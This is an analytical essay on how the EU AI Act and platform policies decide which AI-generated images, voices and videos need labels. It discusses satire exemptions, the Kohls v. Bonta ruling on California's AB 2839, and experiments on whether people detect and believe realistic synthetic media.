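Suppose a campaign group publishes a cartoon of a politician who announces, in a clone of her real voice, that she will cut pensions. The picture resembles the Commission's example of a historical cartoon, which needs no label, but the sound resembles its example of cloned podcast voices, which need one. The Commission tells deployers to assess content as a whole but does not say what to do when the sound would need a label and the picture would not.

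Its closest example is an AI-replicated voice for a fictional character in an audiobook, game or animation, which is not a deep fake as long as nobody is deceived about who is speaking. The test for the politician's clip is likewise whether listeners would think that she really said the words. They could not assume from the drawn face that the voice is fake, because an animation can accompany a genuine recording. If the group presents the clip as leaked audio, it should label the clip. If the clip has her singing about stealing pensioners' biscuits, hardly anyone would think it was a genuine recording. If some listeners did, the group would still have to provide at least the lighter disclosure that the Act allows for satire.

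This is a better result than a test based on the picture alone would give, but someone checking posts from the outside could easily miss the problem. Rijsbosch and colleagues, for instance, assessed what posts showed and used sound only as supporting evidence, because they could not judge audio consistently across languages.

### An impossible scene on a children's channel

The Commission's list of impossible subjects includes people flying without mechanical aids. Under the May draft, a photorealistic video of a boy who ties on a cape and flies from a balcony therefore needed no label.

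The July text says that such subjects fall outside the definition if they defy the laws of nature "and have no potential to mislead". This could set two separate conditions. A children's channel would then need to label the video, because it can foresee that five-year-olds will watch and might believe that the boy can fly. Alternatively, the added words may only explain why impossible scenes are exempt, in which case the video stays outside the definition whoever watches it.

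The Commission's examples support the second reading. It says that an advertisement showing mice arguing about cheese is not a deep fake, without considering whether small children will see it. The requirement that a subject could plausibly exist also seems to depend on what is possible in the world, whatever a particular viewer believes. But the Commission presumably added the proviso for a reason, and it specifically tells deployers to consider children. An exemption for impossible scenes works only if viewers know the scenes are impossible. The first reading therefore fits the purpose of the law better, and a cautious channel would label the video.

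The label may not do much good for a child who believes that a cape lets people fly, because the child may not know what "AI" means. The Commission requires disclosures to be easy for children to understand when children are part of the foreseeable audience, so a spoken explanation would probably be better than an icon.

### The argument for judging deception

The case for the EU's approach can be set out in four steps:

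1. The purpose of a visible label is to stop people from wrongly taking AI-generated content as authentic or true.
2. Whether they do so depends on the message, the setting and the audience as well as on how the content looks.
3. The deployer usually knows these things before publishing, while the provider does not and a platform knows them only in part.
4. The deployer should therefore decide in context whether content needs a label, and looks alone should not settle the question.

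The second step is hard to dispute. A photorealistic castle in a video game misleads nobody, but the same castle in a hotel brochure could mislead someone booking a room.

The first step is more controversial, because someone who favours process labels would want one on the game castle too. The Commission gives some support to both views. It says the rules should reduce deception, impersonation and fraud, but also that knowing content is AI-generated helps people make informed decisions.

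The labels also fit the harm test poorly. Like the platforms' policies, EU law uses that test to choose what to label but then requires a process label, which says how the content was made. Interface's *Contribution to the European Commission’s consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), a think tank's response to the May text, objects that harmless content gets the same label as a potentially misleading deep fake. The label can correct a mistake about authenticity, as with a cloned voice, but it helps much less with the burger.

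The third step is true of honest deployers, but a dishonest one also knows the context and has an interest in concluding that nobody will be fooled. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* asked in 2021 how an enforcement body would investigate deep fakes that nobody had disclosed.

The test for deceptive potential is objective, so a deployer cannot escape it by claiming good intentions. Anyone affected can complain to a national market surveillance authority, and fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Reed Smith advises businesses to record their intended audience and expected distribution channels, which would give an authority evidence to check. The test's effect still depends largely on whether authorities enforce it. The firm wrote in August 2026 that scrutiny of synthetic content came mainly from consumer and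 data protection authorities, and that market surveillance authorities had yet to enforce Article 50.

### Can people apply the test consistently?

Even honest deployers may disagree about what needs a label. *When marketing meets GenAI*, a guide for advertisers by the law firm Bird & Bird, warns that the answer is "not always clear-cut", particularly when content mixes AI-generated and authentic elements.

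The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues gives some idea of how much people disagree. Three of the researchers, all with substantial experience of AI-generated content, coded the posts using a detailed codebook they had refined beforehand. On the 450 posts that two of them coded independently, their agreement on the main labels ranged from 0.59 to 0.69, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They resolved the disagreements by discussion, but described the line between deep fakes and other content as "highly subjective", especially for partly AI-generated posts and videos with several segments.

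Deployers should find some of this easier because they already know whether their content is synthetic, which the coders had to work out. Some of the coders' disagreements were also simple coding errors. But the coders avoided much of the difficulty with context because they expected any post that met the first three criteria to meet the fourth, with a few exceptions such as a news item that openly discussed an AI-generated clip.

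This affected which posts they exempted. They found 177 generated or manipulated posts and classified 75 as deep fakes. About a third of the other 102 were digital graphics, such as infographics and illustrations. Most of the rest failed the test because they showed subjects that could not exist or did not resemble their subjects closely enough. The researchers judged resemblance by whether a post realistically imitated a genuine recording. So when someone applies the EU test without knowing much about the context, it becomes a test of realism again. This is a serious limitation for platforms, which often know little more about the context than the researchers did.

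A deployer who is unsure can add a label with little effort, but viewers will then see more labels on harmless content, and the definition is already broad.

### A broad definition

In ordinary speech, "deep fake" suggests impersonation or malice. Reed Smith reports that technology companies had hoped for a narrower reading than the draft's but did not get one. A realistic synthetic voiceover may need disclosure even if everyone involved has consented to it. Interface concluded from the draft that deployers would have to label any AI-generated scene that could hypothetically be real. The word "plausibly" and the new weight on context narrow this slightly, but a realistic brochure photo of an invented family could still count as a deep fake.

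Photo editing creates more borderline cases. Meding and Sorge describe Google's Best Take feature, which swaps faces between several shots of a group so that everyone is smiling with their eyes open, producing a picture of a moment that never happened. The Commission now says that cosmetic changes and other insignificant edits might not make an image a deep fake, depending on how they affect people's perception. A company's team photo edited this way would probably be exempt. A newspaper that used the same feature on ministers at a tense summit would have a much weaker case for exemption, because their expressions are part of the news.

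Reed Smith responds to the complaint about breadth by arguing that a deep fake in the legal sense need not be deceptive, harmful or unlawful. Professional deployers only have to disclose its origin, and viewers see the word "AI" on a label that doesn't call the content fake. This answers companies' worries about their reputations, but it doesn't help viewers, who may see the same label on the invented family and on a fabricated arrest.

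### When content leaves its audience

A judgement based on context can also become wrong after publication. Suppose a bank trains its staff with a photorealistic video of the finance minister announcing that all banks will close. The trainees know that it is an exercise, so the video does not falsely appear authentic to them and needs no label. If someone then posts it online without that explanation, it could falsely appear authentic to new viewers and so need a label.

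The Commission does not expect deployers to consider distribution beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee, so the bank has probably done nothing wrong. The employee who leaked the video did not generate it, and the platform is not its deployer. Nobody has a duty under Article 50(4) to label the video, although it is now as deceptive as one made to start a bank run.

The exemption is narrower than it may look because, as Reed Smith points out, content designed for copying and sharing has a much wider foreseeable audience. An advertising agency could not show a viral video to a few insiders first and rely on their expectations. But the rule leaves genuine leaks unlabelled, and it would be harsh to hold the bank responsible for them.

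The machine-readable mark is the main safeguard here, because the provider has to add it regardless of the intended audience. Since 2 December 2026, this requirement has also applied to generative systems that were on the EU market before August (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

However, platforms often fail to act on these marks, as Indicator's audit showed. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files from ten AI tools to the four platforms in September 2026. Fifteen of the 17 files contained detectable signals of AI origin, but the platforms labelled only 36 of 59 uploads. The researchers also searched for posts on risky topics such as war and floods. Of the 43 deep fakes they found this way, 14 had a platform's AI label.

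## Realistic works of art, satire and fiction

Viewers can tell that a cartoon is not a recording just by looking at it. A thriller looks like camera footage, but because viewers chose to watch a thriller, they know that nobody really died. A satirical video can look just as real, and its audience may know it is a joke only because a comedian posted it.

Unrealistic content is different from evidently fictional content. Content is unrealistic if it doesn't look like a recording, or if it shows something that could not happen. It is evidently fictional if the audience can tell that nobody is presenting it as fact. A news bulletin might use an animated reconstruction of a plane crash, which looks unrealistic but is presented as fact. A photorealistic film about an imaginary crash looks real, but nobody is presenting the crash as fact.

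A drawing still looks like a drawing after someone copies it, but a copy of a realistic work can easily lose much of what identifies it as fiction, such as the title or the name of the channel, because that information is outside the file.

### The EU's lighter duty

The EU's AI Act requires deployers to disclose deep fakes even in "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" works, but they may do so in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. South Korea has a similar exception for artistic works.

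A work can be evidently fictional and still be a deep fake, which has to look authentic or truthful to somebody. One of the European Commission's examples is a film with a digitally de-aged actor. The audience knows that the story is fiction but may think that a camera recorded the young face.

Another of the Commission's examples is an AI-manipulated image that puts a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock the politician's decisions. The intent must be clear because the Commission interprets the exception strictly. A deployer has to consider whether the work uses recognisable conventions such as irony or exaggeration, whether people associate the place where it appears with art or comedy, and what the audience expects. If the nature of the work could be unclear to the people who see it, the ordinary label applies.

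The guidelines do not explain how to treat an image that most viewers recognise as satire but a few believe is real. Those few may be enough to make the image a deep fake. If they are also enough to make its satirical nature unclear, the lighter duty covers only works whose genre practically everyone recognises, even if some viewers are mistaken about how they were made. That would cover the film but much less deadpan satire, which often fools a few people.

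The Commission gives the example of a deep fake in the style of a teleshopping channel, in which simulated people demonstrate a product. Because the demonstration is meant to persuade viewers to buy the product, the video does not count as evidently creative, however carefully it is staged, and it needs the ordinary label. Other advertisements can count as evidently creative, depending on the case.

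A deep fake that is both informative and creative is always treated as informative, so it needs the ordinary label. This is awkward for satire, which often informs people about politics while mocking it. If any information counted, the Commission's example of the politician might need the ordinary label, because the image comments on real decisions. The rule makes more sense if "informative" means that the work presents the scene itself as fact.

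Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes what the lighter duty involves under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. An ordinary deep fake video needs a label at the start, after interruptions and at regular intervals. For an artistic or satirical work online, the notice can appear beside the frame or in the surrounding interface, as long as people can see it without doing anything. A cinema or gallery can put it at the entrance. The notice can also appear in the opening credits, but one that appears only in the end credits comes too late.

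### When people miss the joke

Audiences do not always recognise satire, even when the publisher is open about it. Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real* describes a series of surveys by the communication researchers Garrett, Bond and Poulsen (2019) on widely shared falsehoods in the United States. They took claims from trending stories, some satirical and others meant to mislead, and asked a representative group of more than 800 Americans whether each claim was true and how confident they were. The surveys covered 120 falsehoods in total. Stories from The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, were among the most shared inaccurate content in almost every survey, and one survey included five falsehoods related to its articles.

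The researchers measured how many Democrats and Republicans called each claim "definitely true". But they asked about claims based on the stories, so the answers don't show how many people read a Babylon Bee article on its own site and took it for news. Some respondents may never have seen the article and found the claim plausible. The surveys are better evidence of what happens when a satirical claim circulates without its source. They also covered written stories, and a video with a cloned voice could be more convincing or more obviously absurd.

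Garrett and colleagues also found that labelling an article as "satire" was "uniquely effective". People were less likely to believe or share the story, and they valued the warning. They also saw the source as less credible, which could harm a satirist. The satirist loses reach too, although some of the lost shares presumably came from people who would have passed the story on as news.

The label in that research identified content as satire. EU law instead requires a label about how the content was made, which doesn't tell viewers whether the speaker's words are a joke. The research therefore supports labeling satire as satire, but it is weaker evidence for an "AI-generated" label.

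### When a clip loses its context

Suppose a comedy programme shows a synthetic finance minister announcing a tax on birthday cakes, with a notice beside the video player saying that the scene is invented. Someone then posts a 20-second recording of it with the caption "He actually said it". As with the bank's leaked training video, the new viewers don't see the notice.

The Commission expects deployers with complicated distribution chains to take proportionate steps to ensure that viewers see their labels, for example through contracts with distributors. Contracts help when a studio licenses a film to a streaming service, but not when a stranger records a clip of it.

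A label inside the picture would be harder to lose, though someone could still crop it out. But it interferes more with the work. California tried to require a prominent label on election satire, and a federal court ruled against the requirement.

### Kohls v. Bonta

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement narrated in an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice. It called Harris, then US vice-president and a presidential candidate, "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day.

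One of them, AB 2839, covered digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. Among other things, it prohibited such media if they showed a candidate saying or doing something that never happened and were "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received the content could sue, even over a repost.

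Satire was lawful only with a notice, in a minimum font size, stating that the media had "been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". Legislators had replaced an outright exception for satire with this requirement, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls.

Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked California's AB 2839 in October 2024. He described most of it as "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (quoted in Ballotpedia, *AI deepfake policy in California*). In August 2025 he found the whole law unconstitutional (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*, 2025).

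California argued that the law did not cover Kohls's videos, because parody does not purport to be an authentic record. But it had earlier told the court that a voter could have concluded that the Harris video was real. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken satirical videos by Kohls and other plaintiffs, including The Babylon Bee, for authentic ones. The law therefore covered satire realistic enough to fool people, unless it carried the notice.

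Mendez then applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He did so partly because AB 2839 punished deceptive content that harmed a candidate but not deceptive content that helped one. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and mentioned robocalls, purportedly from Joe Biden, that encouraged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But he thought the state could have relied on defamation law, fact-checking and replies from other speakers, or passed a narrower law against false statements about, for instance, when and where to vote.

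The compulsory notice also failed because it compelled speech. California compared it to campaign finance disclosures and asked for a more lenient test. Mendez replied that even a compulsory statement of fact triggers strict scrutiny when the speech isn't commercial, and that satirists work in a creative setting where any compelled words intrude on their expression. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke", and the notice would often have filled the entire screen.

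Mendez also found the law too vague. The same fake video might attract some voters to a candidate and repel others, so its maker could not know in advance whether it was likely to do harm. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position. The EU's lighter duty requires a judgement about whether the satire is evident, rather than a prediction of electoral harm. People could disagree about that judgement too, since the governor wanted Kohls's video banned even though it had the word "parody" on it.

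The order bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs, but not against anyone else. The state appealed on 19 September 2025, but the parties' briefs concern the other law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's timeline runs to the briefs of March 2026 and lists no decision by the appeals court. The ruling on AB 2839 therefore appears to stand.

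The appeal could still affect labels. Mendez blocked AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability as publishers of what their users post. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) defends his view that adding a label to a post is similar to editing it, which is a publisher's job. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) adds that AB 2655's labels are unconstitutional compelled speech. If the appeals court agrees with Mendez on Section 230, states in its region will struggle to require platforms to label users' deepfakes, satirical or not.

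### Would a smaller notice be acceptable?

In the AB 2839 case, California suggested that the court strike out the font-size rule and keep the notice, which would then no longer be too burdensome. Mendez refused because the remaining rule would apply to "satire or parody" but not to humourless content made to deceive voters. His objection was to labelling satire alone, and he did not decide whether a small notice on all deceptive election media would be lawful, although strict scrutiny would make it hard to defend. The EU's rule doesn't have the defect Mendez identified, because it covers deep fakes generally and has weaker requirements for satirical ones.

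A small or separate notice does little harm to many works. Viewers can enjoy a film without believing that a 70-year-old actor is really 30, so a line in the opening credits doesn't spoil it. Kohls voluntarily put a parody label on his video, and his lawyers say that his satirical videos have had millions of views, so it is hard to argue that even a small notice would ruin work like his.

But Kohls chose that label himself. Part of the American objection is that the government should not dictate a satirist's words, and requiring a label in a smaller font would still do that. Deadpan satire also depends on a few seconds of uncertainty, which even a discreet notice at the start could spoil. A notice at the end would preserve the joke, but viewers who scrolled past before then would miss it.

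Separate notices are also least useful to the people most likely to be fooled. A notice on the comedy programme's own page doesn't reach people who see the birthday-cake sketch as a reposted clip, and the viewers who do see the notice probably don't need it. The machine-readable mark, which does not affect the joke, is again the main safeguard.

A discreet notice on the original, together with a mark in the file, is therefore reasonable for realistic satire. The EU's icons mention only AI, so willing satirists could improve the notice by adding the word "satire", which Garrett and colleagues found effective.

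## Whether realism makes people believe

Rules that exempt unrealistic content are based on the assumption that the more real something looks, the more people will believe it. This assumption combines three claims. The first is that people cannot tell photorealistic AI images from photographs. The second is that a realistic format makes people more likely to believe the content's message, for instance that a minister took a bribe. The third, which must hold for the exemption to be safe, is that content that doesn't look photographic seldom gives people false beliefs.

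One of the first two claims can be true without the other, much as EU law distinguishes authenticity from truthfulness. Someone who mistakes an AI picture of a beach for a photograph may believe nothing false about the beach.

### What researchers mean by realism

The experiments are hard to compare, partly because researchers measure realism in different ways. In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, Farooq and de Vreese (2025) had 75 people in the UK rate whether each image looked like an actual photograph and whether it showed an event that could really happen, then averaged the ratings. A photorealistic dragon would score high on the first question and low on the second, so it would end up in the middle, along with a mediocre fake of an ordinary street.

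In *Crafting Synthetic Realities*, Peng, Qian and colleagues (2024) recorded separately whether AI images looked like photographs and whether their subjects were plausible. They collected 4,335 pictures that accounts specialising in AI images had posted on Instagram and Twitter in 2022 and 2023, and classified 3,643 of them as photorealistic. Fewer than 9% of the photorealistic pictures had a visible flaw, such as a twisted limb or a misaligned eye. But around 60% combined things that nobody would expect to see together, such as an elderly woman beside a dragon or Pope Francis on a skateboard. People who run such accounts probably like fantasy more than people who want to deceive do, so the proportion would be lower among fake news pictures. Still, many photorealistic images have subjects that reveal they aren't real photographs.

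A third approach, used in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), defines an AI image as photorealistic to the extent that people fail to identify it as AI-generated. This avoids asking people for opinions about style. It also means that the dragon is barely photorealistic, since almost everyone knows it is fake.

India's legal definition resembles this third approach, while YouTube and Meta mostly go by how content looks. If "realistic" just means that people can't tell an image is AI-generated, then realistic images fool people about their origin by definition. The more informative experiments measure realism separately from belief.

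### Telling AI images from photographs

In 2024, Kamali and colleagues put a test on a public website, where 50,444 people tried to tell AI images from photographs. The main set contained 149 photographs and 450 AI images of people, made with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. After the researchers set aside the easiest images, participants correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Only 32% of answers were right for the most convincing AI image, while nearly everyone spotted the least convincing ones.

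The giveaways included:

- anatomy, such as extra fingers or an overlong neck
- style, such as waxy skin or the lighting of a film still
- objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket
- physics, such as shadows that fall in different directions
- social oddities, such as swimwear at a funeral

Participants mentioned anatomy most often in their comments. Faulty objects were harder to notice, and accuracy on images that contained them was 18 percentage points higher with unlimited viewing time than with one second. The gain was 11 points for anatomy and style. Across all the AI images, accuracy rose from 72% after one second to 82% after 20. People scrolling through a feed are closer to the one-second condition, and nobody has told them to look for fakes. Participants were so alert at first that they called 63% of images fake.

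The choice of images also matters. Kamali and colleagues picked their 450 images from more than 3,000, keeping those that did not look obviously artificial. When they ran some of the same prompts again and kept every result, their original picks were harder to detect than 84% of the new images. A deceiver can likewise generate a dozen versions and post the best one. Experiments that use whatever the generator produces therefore tend to understate how well a careful fake works.

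Farooq and de Vreese tested more directly whether people are more likely to believe images that look real. They showed 292 UK adults images of the kind that had circulated as disinformation, each for ten seconds. Participants correctly identified AI images 67% of the time when the images had low realism ratings, but only 54% when the ratings were high. Realism clearly made the fakes harder to detect, though the effect was small, and people still accepted a third of the less realistic ones as authentic. Because the ratings combined photographic look with plausibility, the experiment can't show which of the two caused the difference.

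Results for newer generators vary a great deal. *DF26* (2026), a September test of AI video, reports that viewers called 25.2% of one generator's clips fake and 24.0% of the real videos fake, which suggests that they could not tell the two apart. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 18 real clips and 18 made with three current video tools, and got 60% right. They did worse with nature scenes than with film or historical footage, and often mistook real nature clips for AI.

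Results for portraits are more encouraging. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) analyses data in which young adults correctly identified 84.7% of AI portraits and 85.7% of real ones. They identified 88.9% of the portraits from Google's Imagen 3 and 80.4% of those from ChatGPT. But young adults may be unusually good at this, and both generators are old by late-2026 standards.

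All of these figures will go out of date, so the 76% from 2024 is best read as a measurement of that year's images. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes detection as a "moving target", because generators improve while viewers learn new cues. Generators may be improving faster than viewers learn. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites an experiment with pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors in which detection fell substantially for images from more advanced models.

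The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

The claim that people can't tell AI-generated media from real media is close to true for some recent video and for cloned voices, but too strong for photorealistic images in general. Across these tests, viewers also mistook roughly 14% to 26% of real images and clips for fakes, with the lower figure coming from the young adults judging portraits.

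### Whether a realistic format makes a claim more believable

MIT News' *Is watching believing?* describes two experiments that tested whether format affects belief. Chloe Wittenberg, who co-wrote the MIT brief on labelling, ran them with colleagues on 7,609 Americans. One used 48 political advertisements and the other used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each message, participants watched the video, read a transcript or saw nothing. Those who watched were modestly more likely than those who read the transcript to believe that the events had happened. Video's advantage over text was only a third as large for changes in attitudes and behaviour.

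This was a hard test of video's advantage over text. Hendrix (2021) points out in *Researchers* that the transcripts reproduced every word and described the key visual cues, which an ordinary news article would not do. Video may also attract more attention in a real feed, where people can scroll past text without reading it. Wittenberg's thesis, *Is the Medium Still the Message?* (2023), covers eight experiments with more than 20,000 US adults and similarly concludes that people find political video substantially more believable than transcripts, but that it changes their attitudes only marginally more.

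The 2021 experiments used unmanipulated videos. Fabricated video has shown less of an advantage over other formats. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made political deepfakes with a professional actor and compared them with the same kind of misinformation in text and audio. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the videos convinced over 40% of a representative sample that a made-up scandal had taken place. Headlines and audio recordings were about as convincing.

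One explanation is that flaws in the videos cancelled out the advantage of the format. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, provide some evidence for this. They took 32 short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated, and randomly varied the format in which people encountered each one. Their five preregistered experiments had 2,215 participants in total. The first, with 501 people, gave these results:

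| Format | Correct judgements of real and fabricated speeches |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% |
| Silent video without subtitles | 64% |
| Audio | 81% |
| Video with sound | 86% |

People who could see and hear the speaker were much better at spotting fabrications than people who had only the words. These results suggest that moving from text to video would protect viewers, whereas a realism-based exemption rests on the opposite assumption.

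But that protection came from flaws in the videos, especially in the sound. In a later experiment, Groh and colleagues improved the videos and gave some of them a synthetic voice in place of an actor's impression. Participants recognised 83% of the fakes with the actor's voice and 72% of those with the synthetic voice. If generators remove the remaining flaws, nothing will offset video's general advantage in believability. The *DF26* results suggest that generators have already done this for the pictures in some short clips. The finding that deepfakes are no more credible than text may therefore not hold for video made in 2026, so it can't be relied on to show that realistic video is harmless.

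Even the older evidence was mixed. Groh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found three false news videos more credible than the same stories in text or audio. But Good Authority, a political science website, describes a test with a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Trump. People who saw deceptively edited versions were no more likely to think that Obama had said the words than people who saw the full video, which revealed the trick, but they were much more likely to be unsure.

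### Photorealistic and stylised images

Comparisons of video with text are only a rough guide to the effect of a style exemption, which separates photorealistic pictures from drawn ones. There appears to be no published experiment that shows some people a false claim with a photorealistic AI image, shows others the same claim with a stylised one, and asks whether they believe it. This is surprising, given how many rules depend on the answer.

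In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025), 212 American participants used 0-to-10 scales to rate how realistic 20 AI images were, then how much evidence each image gave for an accompanying false headline, and later how far they believed the headlines. Each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of evidence strength with 0.29 points more. Belief did not vary significantly with how surprising the image was.

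The experiment doesn't show that making an image one point more realistic would raise belief by that amount, because the researchers did not test the same headline with more and less realistic versions of an image. They took existing Midjourney pictures and wrote a headline to match each one, so a picture that seemed far-fetched may also have come with a far-fetched story. All the pictures also imitated photographs, so the least realistic ones were poor fake photographs, and we can learn little about cartoons from them. Viewers may well distrust a bad fake more than a drawing, because only the fake looks like an attempt to deceive.

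A photorealistic picture of a politician looking worried adds little to the claim that he took a bribe, while an equally realistic picture of him taking an envelope of cash seems to prove it. A test of realism would not distinguish the two, so the result for evidence strength is useful in its own right.

One experiment compares image styles, though it measures trust in the person shown. In *Real, Illustrated, or Cartooned?*, Ramsey, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 492 Americans to see a photograph, an AI illustration or an AI cartoon of the same farmer in a field, and asked how credible the farmer was. The ratings did not differ significantly between styles, although 410 participants chose the photograph as the best way to represent a farmer.

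This is weak evidence against the usual assumption, because a farmer standing in a crop field is not a disputed event and nobody needed the picture as proof. Style could matter much more when a picture is the only evidence that something happened.

### False belief without a photographic look

*When photos backfire* (Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, 2021) summarises the finding that people are more likely to judge a claim true when they see it with a related photo, even one that provides no evidence for it. Psychologists call this effect "truthiness", a word they took from the comedian Stephen Colbert.

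In the original experiments, students in New Zealand and Canada had to decide quickly whether various celebrities were alive. If they didn't know the name, a photo of the person at work made them more inclined to say yes. The same photos also made other students more inclined to say yes when asked whether the celebrities were dead. Students were also more ready to accept trivia claims, such as that macadamia nuts are related to peaches, when a picture came with them, even though the picture was no evidence for the claim. The effects were fairly small and clearest when people did not already know the answer.

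The photos in these experiments were genuine, so no one was mistaken about where they came from. It isn't clear that an AI label on a synthetic equivalent would have removed the effect. The more important finding for stylised content is that short verbal descriptions of the photos worked about as well as the photos, so the effect doesn't depend on people trusting cameras.

Zhang and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A photo may make a claim easier to take in, and people may mistake that ease for truth. Or people may treat the photo as tentative evidence. A clear drawing should have much the same effect as a photo under the first explanation but less under the second, since few people think of a cartoon as evidence. The verbal descriptions also worked, which somewhat favours the first explanation, but these experiments did not include drawings. Zhang and colleagues also found that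 the effect can reverse when people judge comparisons.

Repetition may also make people more likely to believe in an image. American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* reports this effect when people see an image again, for both photographs and AI-generated images.

Fabricated documents pose a more serious problem for rules based on how photographic an image looks. In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had commercial image generators present 1,000 false claims about subjects such as elections, health and the economy in ten formats each, including newspaper pages, television news screens, official documents with seals, textbook pages, phone alerts and chat logs. Most of these formats don't need to look like camera footage to be convincing.

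Ye and colleagues then had seven AI models rate how credible the images were as evidence, on a scale from 1 to 5. Images that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 made from straightforward requests averaged about 4.1, where a 4 means that a viewer could reasonably take the image as support for the claim. Twenty people aged 20 to 45 also rated a sample of 1,000 images without knowing how they had been made. Their scores differed slightly from the models' but followed the same pattern across formats, and they also rated GPT-Image-2's images highly.

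The ratings show that the forgeries look convincing, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure effects on belief. Someone who rates a fake government notice as persuasive may still check it before acting on it. The ten formats also did not include charts on their own, so the credibility of a fabricated chart is largely a guess. A reasonable guess is that a neat chart of invented unemployment figures would look credible, because it has no hands or shadows to get wrong.

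Plain text has no photographic look at all, yet it regularly deceives people. In Barari and colleagues' experiment, false headlines were about as convincing as deepfakes. Groh and colleagues' participants did little better than chance when they had only a transcript. The lack of a photographic look therefore doesn't show that AI content is safe, even if written lies were just as effective before generative AI existed.

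### How far the assumption holds

The table applies this evidence to the six cases used earlier to compare the rules. Several entries are inferences, because researchers have tested photographs, faces and speeches far more than anything else.

| Case | Do people mistake its origin? | Does its look make the claim more believable? |
|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic dragon | Rarely, because the subject gives it away | Probably very little |
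| Cartoon of a minister taking a bribe | They know it is a drawing, though perhaps not that AI drew it | Untested; a small truthiness effect is plausible |
| Photorealistic stranger | Often, especially in recent video | Probably, if the picture seems to prove the claim |
| Cloned voice, animated face | Often, because of the voice | Probably, through the voice |
| Fabricated screenshot or chart | Probably often for screenshots; untested for charts | Probably, by resembling a trusted format |
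| Game footage passed off as war | Untested here; likely to depend on the viewer's experience | Probably, if it fits the caption |

The assumption works best for photorealistic people and events that could plausibly exist. Viewers make more mistakes about these images when the images look more real, and some evidence suggests that viewers also believe the accompanying claims more. The assumption also works for voices if a rule assesses the sound separately from the picture. It fails for screenshots and documents if "realistic" means photographic. Comparing an item with genuine ones of its kind, as suggested earlier, works much better for these, because that likeness is roughly what makes Ye and colleagues' forgeries credible.

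Cartoons are the most important case for a style exemption and the one with the least evidence. Researchers could gather more without much difficulty by showing randomly chosen groups the same accusation against a fictional minister as a photorealistic picture, a cartoon or a single line of text, then asking whether they believed it. If the cartoon group believed it no more than the text group, the exemption would be well supported, at least as far as belief is concerned. If the cartoon was as convincing as the photorealistic picture, rule-makers would need another reason to treat the two differently.

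## Harms from stylised content that fools no one

Even if cartoons turned out to be no more convincing than plain text, they could still do harm in other ways. A cartoon can hold a toddler's attention for hours or humiliate the person it depicts without anyone mistaking it for a recording. A label might still help with some of these harms, depending on how they come about.

### Animated videos for small children

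Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) describes how easily people can make cartoons for babies with AI. A YouTuber named Monique Hinton showed her followers how to ask ChatGPT for simple, repetitive lyrics with nonsense words such as "la la", then paste them into an AI video generator. Minutes later she had an animated reel of smiling, dancing children, animals and shapes. Critics call such mass-produced AI content "slop". In *Behind the Screen* (2026), a Brookings Institution webinar about these videos, Rachel Franz of the American children's advocacy group Fairplay said that some AI channels release thousands of videos a month, while a traditional animation studio might release a few.

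When YouTube introduced its disclosure rule in 2024, it exempted "clearly unrealistic content, such as animation" (YouTube, *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*). WTSP interviewed Kate Knibbs, a senior writer at Wired who had looked into AI animation aimed at children, for its television report *AI animation is being used to target kids on YouTube*, which pointed out that the new guidelines did not address the trend.

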